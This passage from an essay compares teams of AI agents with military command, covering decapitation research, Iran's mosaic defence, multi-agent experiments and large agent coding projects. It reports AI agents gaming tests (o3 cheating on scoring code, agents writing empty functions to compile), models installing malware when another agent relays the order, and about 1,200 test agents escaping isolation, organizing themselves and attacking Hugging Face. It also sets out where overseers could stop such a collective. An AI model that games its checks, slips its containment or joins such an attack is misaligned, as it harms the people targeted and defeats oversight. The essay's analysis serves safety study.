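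Agents have gamed the measure of success at much higher rates, but the rates depend heavily on the setting. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of mostly software tasks and 30.4 per cent on a set of AI research tasks, where the agent could see the code that scored it. At those rates, a collective of 1,200 would have about 8 cheating agents or about 365. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so agents could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set. Stricter instructions almost eliminated the cheating on an easier set.

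An agent may also obey someone who has no authority over it. In the first version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make 17 models install malicious software. Seven did so when the instruction came directly from a user, and 14 did so when another agent passed it on. The study counted the models that failed under its test conditions, not how often each would fail in ordinary use. It still points to a danger specific to collectives, because a model that refuses an instruction from an outsider may follow the same instruction from another agent. The chain of command partly protects armies from this problem, since a soldier need not take orders from just anyone in uniform.

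Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they happen now.

Roll call usually exposes a deserter by the next morning, but an agent that has rigged its own test reports success, and its work is combined with that of the other agents. Copies of an agent are also likely to find the same shortcut for the same reason, whereas a soldier who leaves because his child is ill gives his neighbour no reason to go. The remedies resemble Frederick's precautions against desertion more than Moltke's trust in his subordinates, though they require far fewer resources than cavalry patrols. A company running the agents can hide the scoring code from them, let them reach only the files they need, and use something other than an agent's own report to judge whether the job is done.

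## Attacks on command and control, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2025

Desertion and shirking weaken an army from within. An enemy can also try to disable it by killing its leaders and cutting the lines that carry their orders.

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, built a theory of air war on this idea. He described any organized enemy, whether a state or a drug cartel, as five rings. From the centre outward, they are leadership and its communications, essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as roads and factories, the population, and the armed forces. Warden compared leadership to the brain. He argued that a machine can stand in for the heart or the lungs but nothing can replace the brain, so armed forces without direction hardly matter.

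Warden wanted air forces to strike many targets at once, which he called parallel attack, because a state has only a few hundred vital targets. If a state has 300 and can repair ten a day, bombers that hit two a day do no lasting damage, while bombers that hit 100 a day shut down all 300 within four days. He admitted that leaders are hard to reach. If bombers could not reach them, he proposed damaging the other rings until the leaders gave in or could no longer act.

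Boyd also wanted to paralyse an enemy, but by confusing it. Fadok, who compared the two men, describes Warden's aim as physical paralysis, through strikes that start with the leadership and work outward.

### Iraq, January and February 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Warden's staff in Washington drafted a plan called Instant Thunder, which listed 84 targets to hit in six days. The American commander's planners kept its core and added a long campaign against the Iraqi army in Kuwait. The bombing began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 43 days. Ground troops attacked only in the last four.

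On the first night of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad's main telephone exchange. Later raids hit ministries, command bunkers, radio relays and bridges that carried fibre-optic cables. Of the campaign's approximately 42,000 strikes, roughly 260 were against leadership targets and 580 against military communications, about two per cent in total. More than half were against Iraqi ground forces.

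Saddam Hussein could still give his army orders. In the second week of the bombing he travelled to Basra to brief the generals who were about to attack into Saudi Arabia. On 29 January their troops crossed the border and took the town of Khafji, which they held for about two days. On the night of 25 February Baghdad ordered the army out of Kuwait, and it began to leave. Baghdad radio also announced the withdrawal, so a unit whose military communications had failed could have heard the order on an ordinary radio.

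Orders that needed quick replies fared much worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Communications Gone, Iraqis Maneuvered in the Dark* describes the second day of the ground war, when a US Marine division with an exposed flank waited for a counterattack. The Iraqis took six hours to make a few weak attacks in the wrong places. An American intelligence officer blamed the wrecked communications. He was speaking within days of the victory, and the delay had other possible causes, since five weeks of bombing had also destroyed tanks and frightened crews.

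Slowing communications is easier than cutting them. If a headquarters can reach its army by five routes, and bombing leaves each one a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A single route can carry an order as short as "leave Kuwait", but not the hundreds of messages that a counterattack by several divisions requires. The estimate assumes that the routes fail independently, which they don't if two cables cross the same bridge and one strike can cut both.

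The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, credits the bombing with considerable effects on Iraqi command and control. But it says that much about the effect on Iraq's military system and regime "remains opaque", because its researchers had no Iraqi records. Some Iraqi orders have since come to light, and they make the army's passivity harder to interpret, because a battery that stayed silent may have been following orders rather than cut off from Baghdad. According to *Liberating Kuwait*, a Marine Corps history, Iraq chose to "hunker down" and preserve what it could, and on 21 January Saddam told his air defences to conserve their weapons and equipment.

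### Pape's objection

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that attacks on leadership seldom work. Leaders are hard to find, and killing one often brings in a successor with the same policy. A modern state has spare communications, and an army already in position can fight on standing orders. Pape thought air power succeeded in 1991 where it destroyed the Iraqi army's ability to hold Kuwait.

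Warden's supporters can answer that the attack on Baghdad was small, that the weather was unusually bad, and that Washington restricted raids on the capital after bombs killed several hundred civilians in the Al Firdos bunker on 13 February. They can also say that Pape sets the standard too high, since a command system that responds six hours late is already failing.

That answer is fair, but accepting it means giving up the strong form of the theory. Saddam stayed in power, his army obeyed the order that mattered most, and it collapsed only when ground forces attacked troops whom aircraft had bombed for weeks. The theory was still influential. Davis writes in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* that the 1991 pattern became the template for American air operations over Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, and that Warden's ideas strongly influenced the planners in the Balkans. War on the Rocks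 published a complaint that Warden's model had led the Air Force to overlook long campaigns against enemy supplies and movement, which are slower but have a better record.

Leaders remained hard to hit. In the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American aircraft made about 50 strikes on senior Iraqis, and Human Rights Watch found that none had killed its intended target.

### Groups that lose their leaders

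Governments have killed or captured enough leaders of terrorist and insurgent groups for researchers to study the results statistically. Researchers call this tactic leadership decapitation and disagree about whether it works.

Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those whose leaders were killed or captured were more likely to end. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work* found that removing leaders also helps in wars against insurgents. Jenna Jordan found the reverse in a 2009 article. Her later *Leadership Decapitation* examines more than a thousand cases and argues that the outcome depends on a group's organization, ideology and popular support.

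| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 cases, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | 53% of the first ended, and 70% of the second |
| Price | 207 groups, with 204 killings or captures of leaders | Each group's risk of ending, year by year | Losing a leader raised the risk |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents | Successful and failed attempts | Government victory roughly 30 percentage points more likely after a success |

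The studies measure different outcomes. A group can survive for decades and do little, or carry out more attacks just before it falls apart. Jordan, reviewing the other two studies, noted that they define effectiveness differently. *Terrorist retaliation* (Hepworth, 2014) uses a narrower measure, the attacks by al-Qaeda and related groups in the two months before and after the deaths of four top leaders. It covers more than 300 attacks and finds no sign of retaliation and no change in frequency. Jordan's book reports that Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year, according to a review from NDU Press (2023). Both results can be true, because Hepworth studied four deaths in one network, while Jordan compared types of group over a longer period.

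Jordan's simple percentages would make decapitation look useless even if it did some good, for two reasons. Governments hunt the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which are often the hardest to destroy, and a group that lasts 30 years has more time to lose a leader than one that lasts two. Price avoided the second problem by comparing groups that were still active at the same age. Johnston dealt with much of the first by looking only at groups whose leaders someone had tried to kill or capture, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. His design is the strongest of the three, but an attempt may also fail because the group is well organized, which would bias his result too.

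Price's other findings are more useful for armies. Harvard's Belfer Center, which summarized his work, reports that groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned, died naturally or was expelled. So the danger lies in the change of leader, whatever the cause. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not, but after about twenty years the effect had almost gone. Price thinks terrorist groups find succession difficult because they are violent and secret and rely on shared values, so a new leader cannot simply take over an office. An army has ranks, deputies and files to help a new leader take over.

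### Iran's mosaic

Iran organised its forces to survive the loss of its leaders. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, had watched the United States overthrow Saddam's government in three weeks in 2003. In 2005 Mohammad Ali Jafari, then head of the Guards' strategic studies centre, oversaw the writing of a doctrine called mosaic defence. According to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), he put it into practice as the Guards' commander in September 2008 by dividing the force into 31 provincial corps. Each could fight in its own area without permission from Tehran.

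On 13 June 2025 Israel killed the chief of Iran's general staff, Mohammad Bagheri, the Guards' commander, Hossein Salami, and the heads of the joint wartime headquarters and the missile force. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei named successors almost at once, and Iran fired missiles at Israel that evening. Israel killed the new head of the joint headquarters, Ali Shadmani, four days later. According to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026), foreign minister Abbas Araghchi later said that Iran had replaced its dead commanders "very soon" and retaliated in under 12 hours. His account of the timing is close to the public record, but it is better evidence about succession than about the mosaic, because Khamenei was alive to make the appointments.

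On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time killing Khamenei and Mohammad Pakpour, who had succeeded Salami. Araghchi said on 1 March that Iran's units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance (RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*). Those instructions served as the commander's intent. Iran kept firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and energy sites in the Gulf. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), this resilience was remarkable and caught the United States off guard.

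Iran's continued missile fire is weaker evidence for its decentralized "mosaic" doctrine than it appears. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies took the firing as a sign that central command still worked. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told RFE/RL that the mosaic was designed to help provinces resist an invading army. A missile crew with a list of targets needs much less judgment than a provincial commander fighting an invasion.

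The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) judges that the killings in both wars "likely degraded" Iran's ability to coordinate and respond. It cites a New York Times report from late March that the strikes had made it harder for Iran to plan retaliation. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a security think tank, expected scattered units to be harder to destroy but too weak to achieve much. He expected the best of them to keep fighting while others fell into confusion.

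Scattered units are also harder for their own government to restrain. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses had warned years earlier that the provincial system could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf. In the first week of the 2026 war, attacks on Gulf countries left Iran diplomatically isolated, according to The National (2026). It is unclear whether Tehran wanted all of those attacks. To stop such a war, the government has to reach 31 commanders, and each has to believe the message.

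Iran rebuilt its central command after the fighting. *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* (Sharifi) reports that the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, made six senior military appointments in 48 hours in August 2026. He also completed a merger of the general staff with the joint wartime headquarters. The JNS opinion article *Iran’s new command structure is built for the long haul* interprets this as an attempt to keep the system working through another such campaign. Iran found successors for dead generals within days, but it was still filling gaps in the command structure more than five months later. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) describes the new men as hardliners, which fits Pape's warning that a successor may be no easier to deal with.

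### Where someone could stop an AI collective

People may need to stop an AI collective because it has made a serious mistake, because criminals are using it, or because it is doing something nobody authorized. The places where they could act resemble Warden's rings:

| Point of control | Nearest military equivalent | What happens when someone shuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | General and staff | Other agents continue with their last instructions |
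| Message channels and shared files | Radio and telephone | Agents continue separately, and their work stops fitting together |
| Computing sites and their power | Food and fuel | Every agent at the site stops |
| The shared model | None | Every copy that depends on the provider stops |

Warden's order of importance is almost reversed for a collective of AI agents, because the orchestrator is the easiest part to replace. An army can promote a new general in hours, but it has spent about 30 years training that person. A new copy of an orchestrator starts in seconds and needs only the old one's notes. If the notes are 100,000 tokens long, a replacement that reads ten million tokens a day needs about 15 minutes to catch up. Without notes, it has to reconstruct the plan from the workers' reports and may get it wrong.

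Price's result about young groups suggests that a collective probably depends heavily on its orchestrator if it has just formed and has written little down, but not if it has good shared records. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, activity dropped after the runs of some coordinating agents ended, so losing coordinators can matter in practice. But removing them is not a reliable way to stop a collective.

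Closing a collective's message channels puts it in roughly the same position as Iraq's army in February 1991. Each agent can still do simple work alone, but joint work goes wrong. Closing the channels is a poor way to stop agents that could each cause harm separately, because it also cuts off the overseer who might tell them to halt.

Cutting off computing or electricity is the surest physical control, since no agent can run without both. But a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as the collective, and a sudden loss of power can leave a payment half made or damage a database. The operator of the computers can usually end particular agents' runs without affecting other customers, provided it knows which runs belong to the collective.

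Overseers can stop AI agents that share a model in a way that no enemy could stop an army, because soldiers don't depend on one supplier for their ability to think. If a company runs the model on its own computers and agents reach it over the internet, the company can refuse further requests, and every agent stops at its next step. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can no longer switch off the copies that other people run.

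Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a misleading document that persuades one copy to delete files will probably persuade most of the others. By comparison, a trick that fools one officer in a hundred fools about 12 in a force of 1,200. An attacker can exploit this shared weakness as easily as a legitimate overseer can, so it is more a danger to manage than a way to stop the agents. The owner's best protection is to fix the flaw in the model, which corrects every copy that uses the new version.

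Mission command creates a problem for whoever holds these controls. An officer who loses contact is supposed to carry on within his commander's intent, and Iran built its mosaic on the same rule. Agents that followed it would keep working through a network failure, but they would also keep working after someone had cut the link to stop them. Designers can instead have an agent that loses contact with its overseer finish its current step, save its work and wait. A ten-minute failure that idles 1,200 agents then loses 200 hours of agent time. That is probably too cautious where mistakes are easy to undo, but the delay is worth accepting for agents that move money or control machinery.

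## Controlled experiments and large projects with teams of AI agents

The harm to an AI collective when its communication channels fail depends on how much its agents need to tell one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this for small teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team. In 2026 they extended the study to 260 combinations of task, model and structure.

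### Five ways to organize a team

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The tasks were financial analysis, web research, office work, planning in the game Minecraft, repairing software and running commands on a computer. Every structure had the same tools, the same instructions and a similar budget, on average 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The structures correspond roughly to command arrangements:

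- **Single:** one agent does the whole job, like an officer sent out alone.
- **Independent:** three agents work without contact, and the system joins their answers without comparing them, like a headquarters that staples three patrol reports together.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator divides the job among three agents, who report only to it.
- **Decentralized:** three agents with no superior debate the job for three rounds, like a council of war.
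- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who also talk to one another as neighbouring units do.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

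A turn is one step in which an agent reasons and responds, and overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. The centralized team took 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, an overhead of 285 per cent. Because the budget was fixed, taking more turns left fewer tokens for reasoning in each one, about 670 for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. The three kinds of team whose agents communicated solved about as many tasks as a single agent did, but took between 3.6 and 6.2 times as many turns.

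The budgets were less equal than this suggests. The study's settings allowed a single agent ten steps and a centralized team up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). Some of the measured overhead may therefore reflect the teams' higher step limit. The higher limit also makes the teams' average result look worse, since they did no better even with more steps available.

The error amplification value of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, made from the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 per cent that single agents failed. Centralized teams failed 54 per cent, so a central checker prevented the loss that unchecked teams suffered but did not make a team better than one agent working alone.

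The hybrid teams, which added direct contact between neighbours to a hierarchy, had the highest overhead and gained nothing from it. Military practice recommends such contact because it takes little effort. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams and 1.8 per cent in centralized ones. But an orchestrator with three subordinates can follow all of them, so contact between neighbours adds little. It would add more in a force with five levels of command.

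### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. The table gives the change in the share of tasks solved by two kinds of team, relative to the single agent's share.

| Task | Solved by a single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
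| Running commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

A question about a company is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can look at its operations. An orchestrator then combines their findings. With this arrangement, the share of financial tasks solved rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

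Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks in the right pattern and crafting the wall. When an orchestrator divided this job among three agents, one looked up the recipe, which takes a single search, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and the team used its budget on messages about the other two agents' tasks.

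Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics give it weaker support. Their strictest test supports the claim that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, but the evidence that extra agents help less on easy tasks falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.105). The 45 per cent rule is a reasonable first guess for a manager, though results on the command-line tasks also got worse under an orchestrator, even though single agents did poorly on them.

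### From three agents to 1,200

The researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For three agents, the formula gives about 24 turns, or 8 per agent. For ten, it gives 2.72 × 10.5^1.724, or about 157 turns, nearly 16 per agent. The number of turns per agent thus doubles as the team grows from three to ten. The total rises more slowly than the number of possible pairs of agents.

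The formula gives about 554,000 turns for 1,200 agents, or 460 for each agent, but the experiments don't support extending it that far. The researchers fitted it to averages from very small teams, and the largest team they tried had nine agents. Even in small teams, the number of turns depends on more than the number of agents, since three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1.

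The nine-agent tests used two Google models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents and then declined. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a centralized team gained little from growing beyond five agents.

The researchers' full statistical model, which predicts success from the task, the AI model and the team structure, explains 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results, or 41 per cent with a different measure of an AI model's ability. It correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of held-out cases. For three newer AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but a centralized or decentralized team did best each time. Developers have since replaced those models too, so the percentages are probably out of date. The contrast between dividing a financial question and dividing a three-step recipe should hold for longer,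 because it comes mostly from the tasks.

### Sixteen agents and no orchestrator

In 2026 several developers set teams of agents to work on projects thousands of times larger than these tasks. The developers reported on their own work, two used their own employer's models, and people are more likely to write up a project that succeeded. Such projects are also unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68 per cent of the agents in business use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

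Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. The job took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

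The agents divided up the work as they went. Each agent chose what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that stores the code, rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. Each agent also decided how to solve its problem and merged its own changes with the other agents' work.

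This went well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. But building Linux was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he could trust. He had GCC compile most of the files in Linux and the new compiler compile the rest, chosen at random. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different fault.

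The agents never fully finished the compiler. It still relied on GCC for a small part of starting up Linux on some machines, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner was testing a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for its maker, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

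Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and turned the answers into a guide. Agents then went through the whole program and listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

He ran about 50 workflows, scripts that assign tasks to agents in a fixed sequence. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked only for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. In military terms, this was a tooth-to-tail ratio (fighting troops to support troops) of one to three. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once in four separate copies of the code. The agents could decide how to write a function in Rust, but not what it should do or in what order to work.

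Several things went wrong early on:

- Two minutes after the full run began, agents sharing one copy of the code started using commands that set aside or erased one another's work. Sumner banned those commands.
- Told to get the program to compile, agents replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within hours the trick stopped.
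- Some tests filled the disk or exhausted the machine's network connections, and crashed it several times.

Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and let the workflow redo the work instead of repairing the code by hand. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents treated as a list of tasks divided by section of the program. They then turned to Bun's existing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

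Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, when every test passed. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year, but nobody tested that estimate or tried the port with one agent. At most 64 agents worked for those 11 days, which is about 700 agent-days. Speed was the team's clearest contribution, since a lone agent working at the same pace might have needed nearly two years.

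### Cursor's browser and database

Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, tried several command arrangements while its agents built a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that hundreds of agents took part. The engineer in charge, Wilson Lin, told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 were running at the peak.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains why he abandoned all but his last arrangement. He began with equal agents that coordinated through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three. They also chose small, safe tasks and avoided hard ones. Carlini's similar method worked with 16 agents, probably because each task had its own file and Git resolved conflicts between agents.

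Lin then put one agent in charge of planning, handing out tasks, checking, merging and deciding when to stop. It did all of this badly, and sometimes stopped working for no clear reason. In the final design, a planner agent owned the whole project and wrote no code. It could give part of the project to a subplanner, which owned that part much as a corps commander owned his road, and could divide it again. Workers took single tasks, each on its own copy of the code, and sent back one report with their doubts and findings. They had no information about the rest of the project.

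Lin removed an agent that inspected every change before it joined the shared code, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. He also stopped requiring each change to be free of errors, since one small mistake had halted all work while many agents rushed to fix it. The error rate stayed low and steady afterwards, although someone still had to clean up the code before a release. Carlini had tightened his checks with 16 agents, but strict checks cause more delay as more agents wait for them.

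The browser ran, but Cursor never meant it for public use. Willison quotes Cursor describing the effort as "trillions of tokens". At a dollar per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars.

Cursor later ran the closest thing available to a controlled experiment with large teams, which The Decoder reports. It gave its old and new systems the 835-page manual for SQLite, a common database program, and had them rebuild the program without its source code or access to the internet. In runs with the model Grok 4.5, the results were very different:

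| After two hours, or at the point given | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts over the most disputed file | 7,771, from 1,173 agents | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, three of them for the same job | 9 |

In the old system, planners who didn't know about each other built the same thing in different ways. The new system had planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and the compiler checked that the code still pointed to those documents. A neutral agent settled conflicts. All the new runs eventually passed every test. Cursor changed many things, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Models trained on public code had also probably seen SQLite's source.

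The new runs cost between $1,339 and $20,057, depending mainly on which model the workers used. The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 for planning and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 for the rest. Its planners produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for two-thirds of the bill, so the size of a collective's headquarters depends on whether one measures it in tokens or dollars. Kim and colleagues had found that a better model helped more as a worker than as an orchestrator in all three model families they tried. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Composer is cheap but scores about as well as much more expensive models, according to The Decoder.

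### Which kind of command?

The Bun port was closest to detailed command. Sumner set the sequence, the boundaries, the style of translation and the forbidden commands. He had more complete information than a wartime headquarters, because the old program described almost everything the new one should do. He could also correct a bad order within hours and repeat the step, whereas a general cannot repeat a lost battle. In the later stages he gave the agents more freedom, because an agent told to make a failing test pass can choose its own method.

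Cursor's planners issued something closer to mission orders and let the workers choose the method. Armies expect soldiers to know the purpose two levels up, but Cursor's workers did not even know their planner's larger goal. They were like Bernadotte in 1806, who knew his destination and little else. Cursor could tolerate this because a planner read each worker's report and could issue a new task to repair a mistake.

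The agents that built Carlini's compiler had no commander. Like the self-synchronizing units of network-centric warfare, they coordinated through a shared view of the situation, which in their case was the shared code. They stopped making progress as soon as they all saw the same problem in it.

Prussian regulations in 1906 called for officers to change orders that no longer fit the situation, but none of the three projects called for agents to do so. Lin found that agents carried out poor instructions to the end. When he told them to implement the official browser standards, they worked extensively on features that hardly anyone uses. They paid too little attention to speed until he set explicit limits. He came to think that stating limits worked better than listing tasks, and that agents did best with a full account of what he wanted and room to use their judgment. Armies had reached much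 the same view about orders, though Lin's evidence is one engineer's experience with models that have since been replaced.

### Tests in place of a commander's judgment

An automatic test runs a program and compares what happens with what should happen. In military terms, it is an end state written so precisely that a computer can check it. Bun's tests made more than a million such comparisons in each full run on Linux. They checked the program itself, so an agent's false report of success did not affect the results.

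Tests also reduce how much agents need to communicate. Each failing test is a small task that can be checked separately, so 64 agents can work on 64 of them without conferring. When a single test covered the whole task, as with Linux, Carlini's team did no better than one agent until he found a way to split it up. This is a clear example of the reorganization that van Creveld recommended to armies.

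But a test checks only what somebody thought to write down. Carlini says his tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Sumner's agents made their code compile by writing empty functions. After all of Bun's tests had passed, users and developers still found 19 new faults. In one, a necessary action was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so it ran in the test version but not in the released one. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests never reached that limit, so they missed the fault, which appeared in real projects.

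Agents may also cheat on a test they can see, as o3 did in METR's runs. Cursor's agents did not know that the SQLite tests existed, so they could not tailor their code to them. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and none were skipped.

People had written Bun's tests over several years, and the compiler and database projects also relied on tests that others had built for their own purposes. The judgment a commander would otherwise have to supply was already built into those tests. Lin had no such tests for whether a browser was good enough, so he had to keep rewriting his instructions as he saw what the agents produced. A company that wants agents to run a sales campaign or negotiate a contract will usually be in Lin's position. It will have some numbers to check, but few will fully measure success, and a person will still have to decide whether the result is what the company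 wanted.

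## The 1,200 agents that organized themselves in July 2026

Carlini, Sumner and Lin each chose how their agents would work together, but in July 2026 a much larger group organized itself. OpenAI had meant to keep apart the AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to reach one another. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

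OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spend six days with the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how the group formed, using its messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

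### The message board

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and a limit on how much computing it could use before its run ended. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a short request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

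Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by the words agents used to label them. The table leaves out about 5,200 files.

| Kind of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims to a task and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

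The 5 per cent for coordination covers only part of the overhead. Agents also coordinated by asking and answering questions, and the table doesn't count the time they spent reading.

The board saved the agents many separate conversations, because a message posted once could be read by everyone. About 25,000 messages named a sender or recipient in a form that the researchers' search could recognize. Even if each of those had linked a different pair of agents, they would have covered under 4 per cent of the 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 agents.

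### A founder and its successor

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder, whose own budget was running down, put its notes in a file for the newcomer, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". The newcomer saw from the notes which questions the founder had already settled, and thanked it.

The successor soon became the board's best-known coordinator. It reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything. In one early message, it proposed which parts of a problem another agent should take, leaving the method to that agent, then listed the parts it was taking itself and asked for a reply.

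The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from close to 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Over the periods when it was active, its share was about 10 per cent. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, so the share among all agents could be anywhere between about 15 and 50 per cent.

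The agents appear to have been organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), in which a new boss assigned jobs across the swarm. Agents other than the coordinator sent nine out of ten assignments, and the coordinator could not make anyone obey. Its influence came from a large budget, good notes and an early start.

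Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. One of them became a main coordinator soon after making the breakthrough the others were waiting for, and participants divided the work into what they called lanes. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that only 25 had joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the others apparently read the board and chose their own role, much as Carlini's agents had chosen their own bugs.

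### Mailboxes and signatures

By the evening of 9 July the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, about as much text as 25 novels, though much of it was pieces of files. One agent created a mailbox, a separate folder for messages addressed to it, and announced it on the board, but nobody ever wrote to it.

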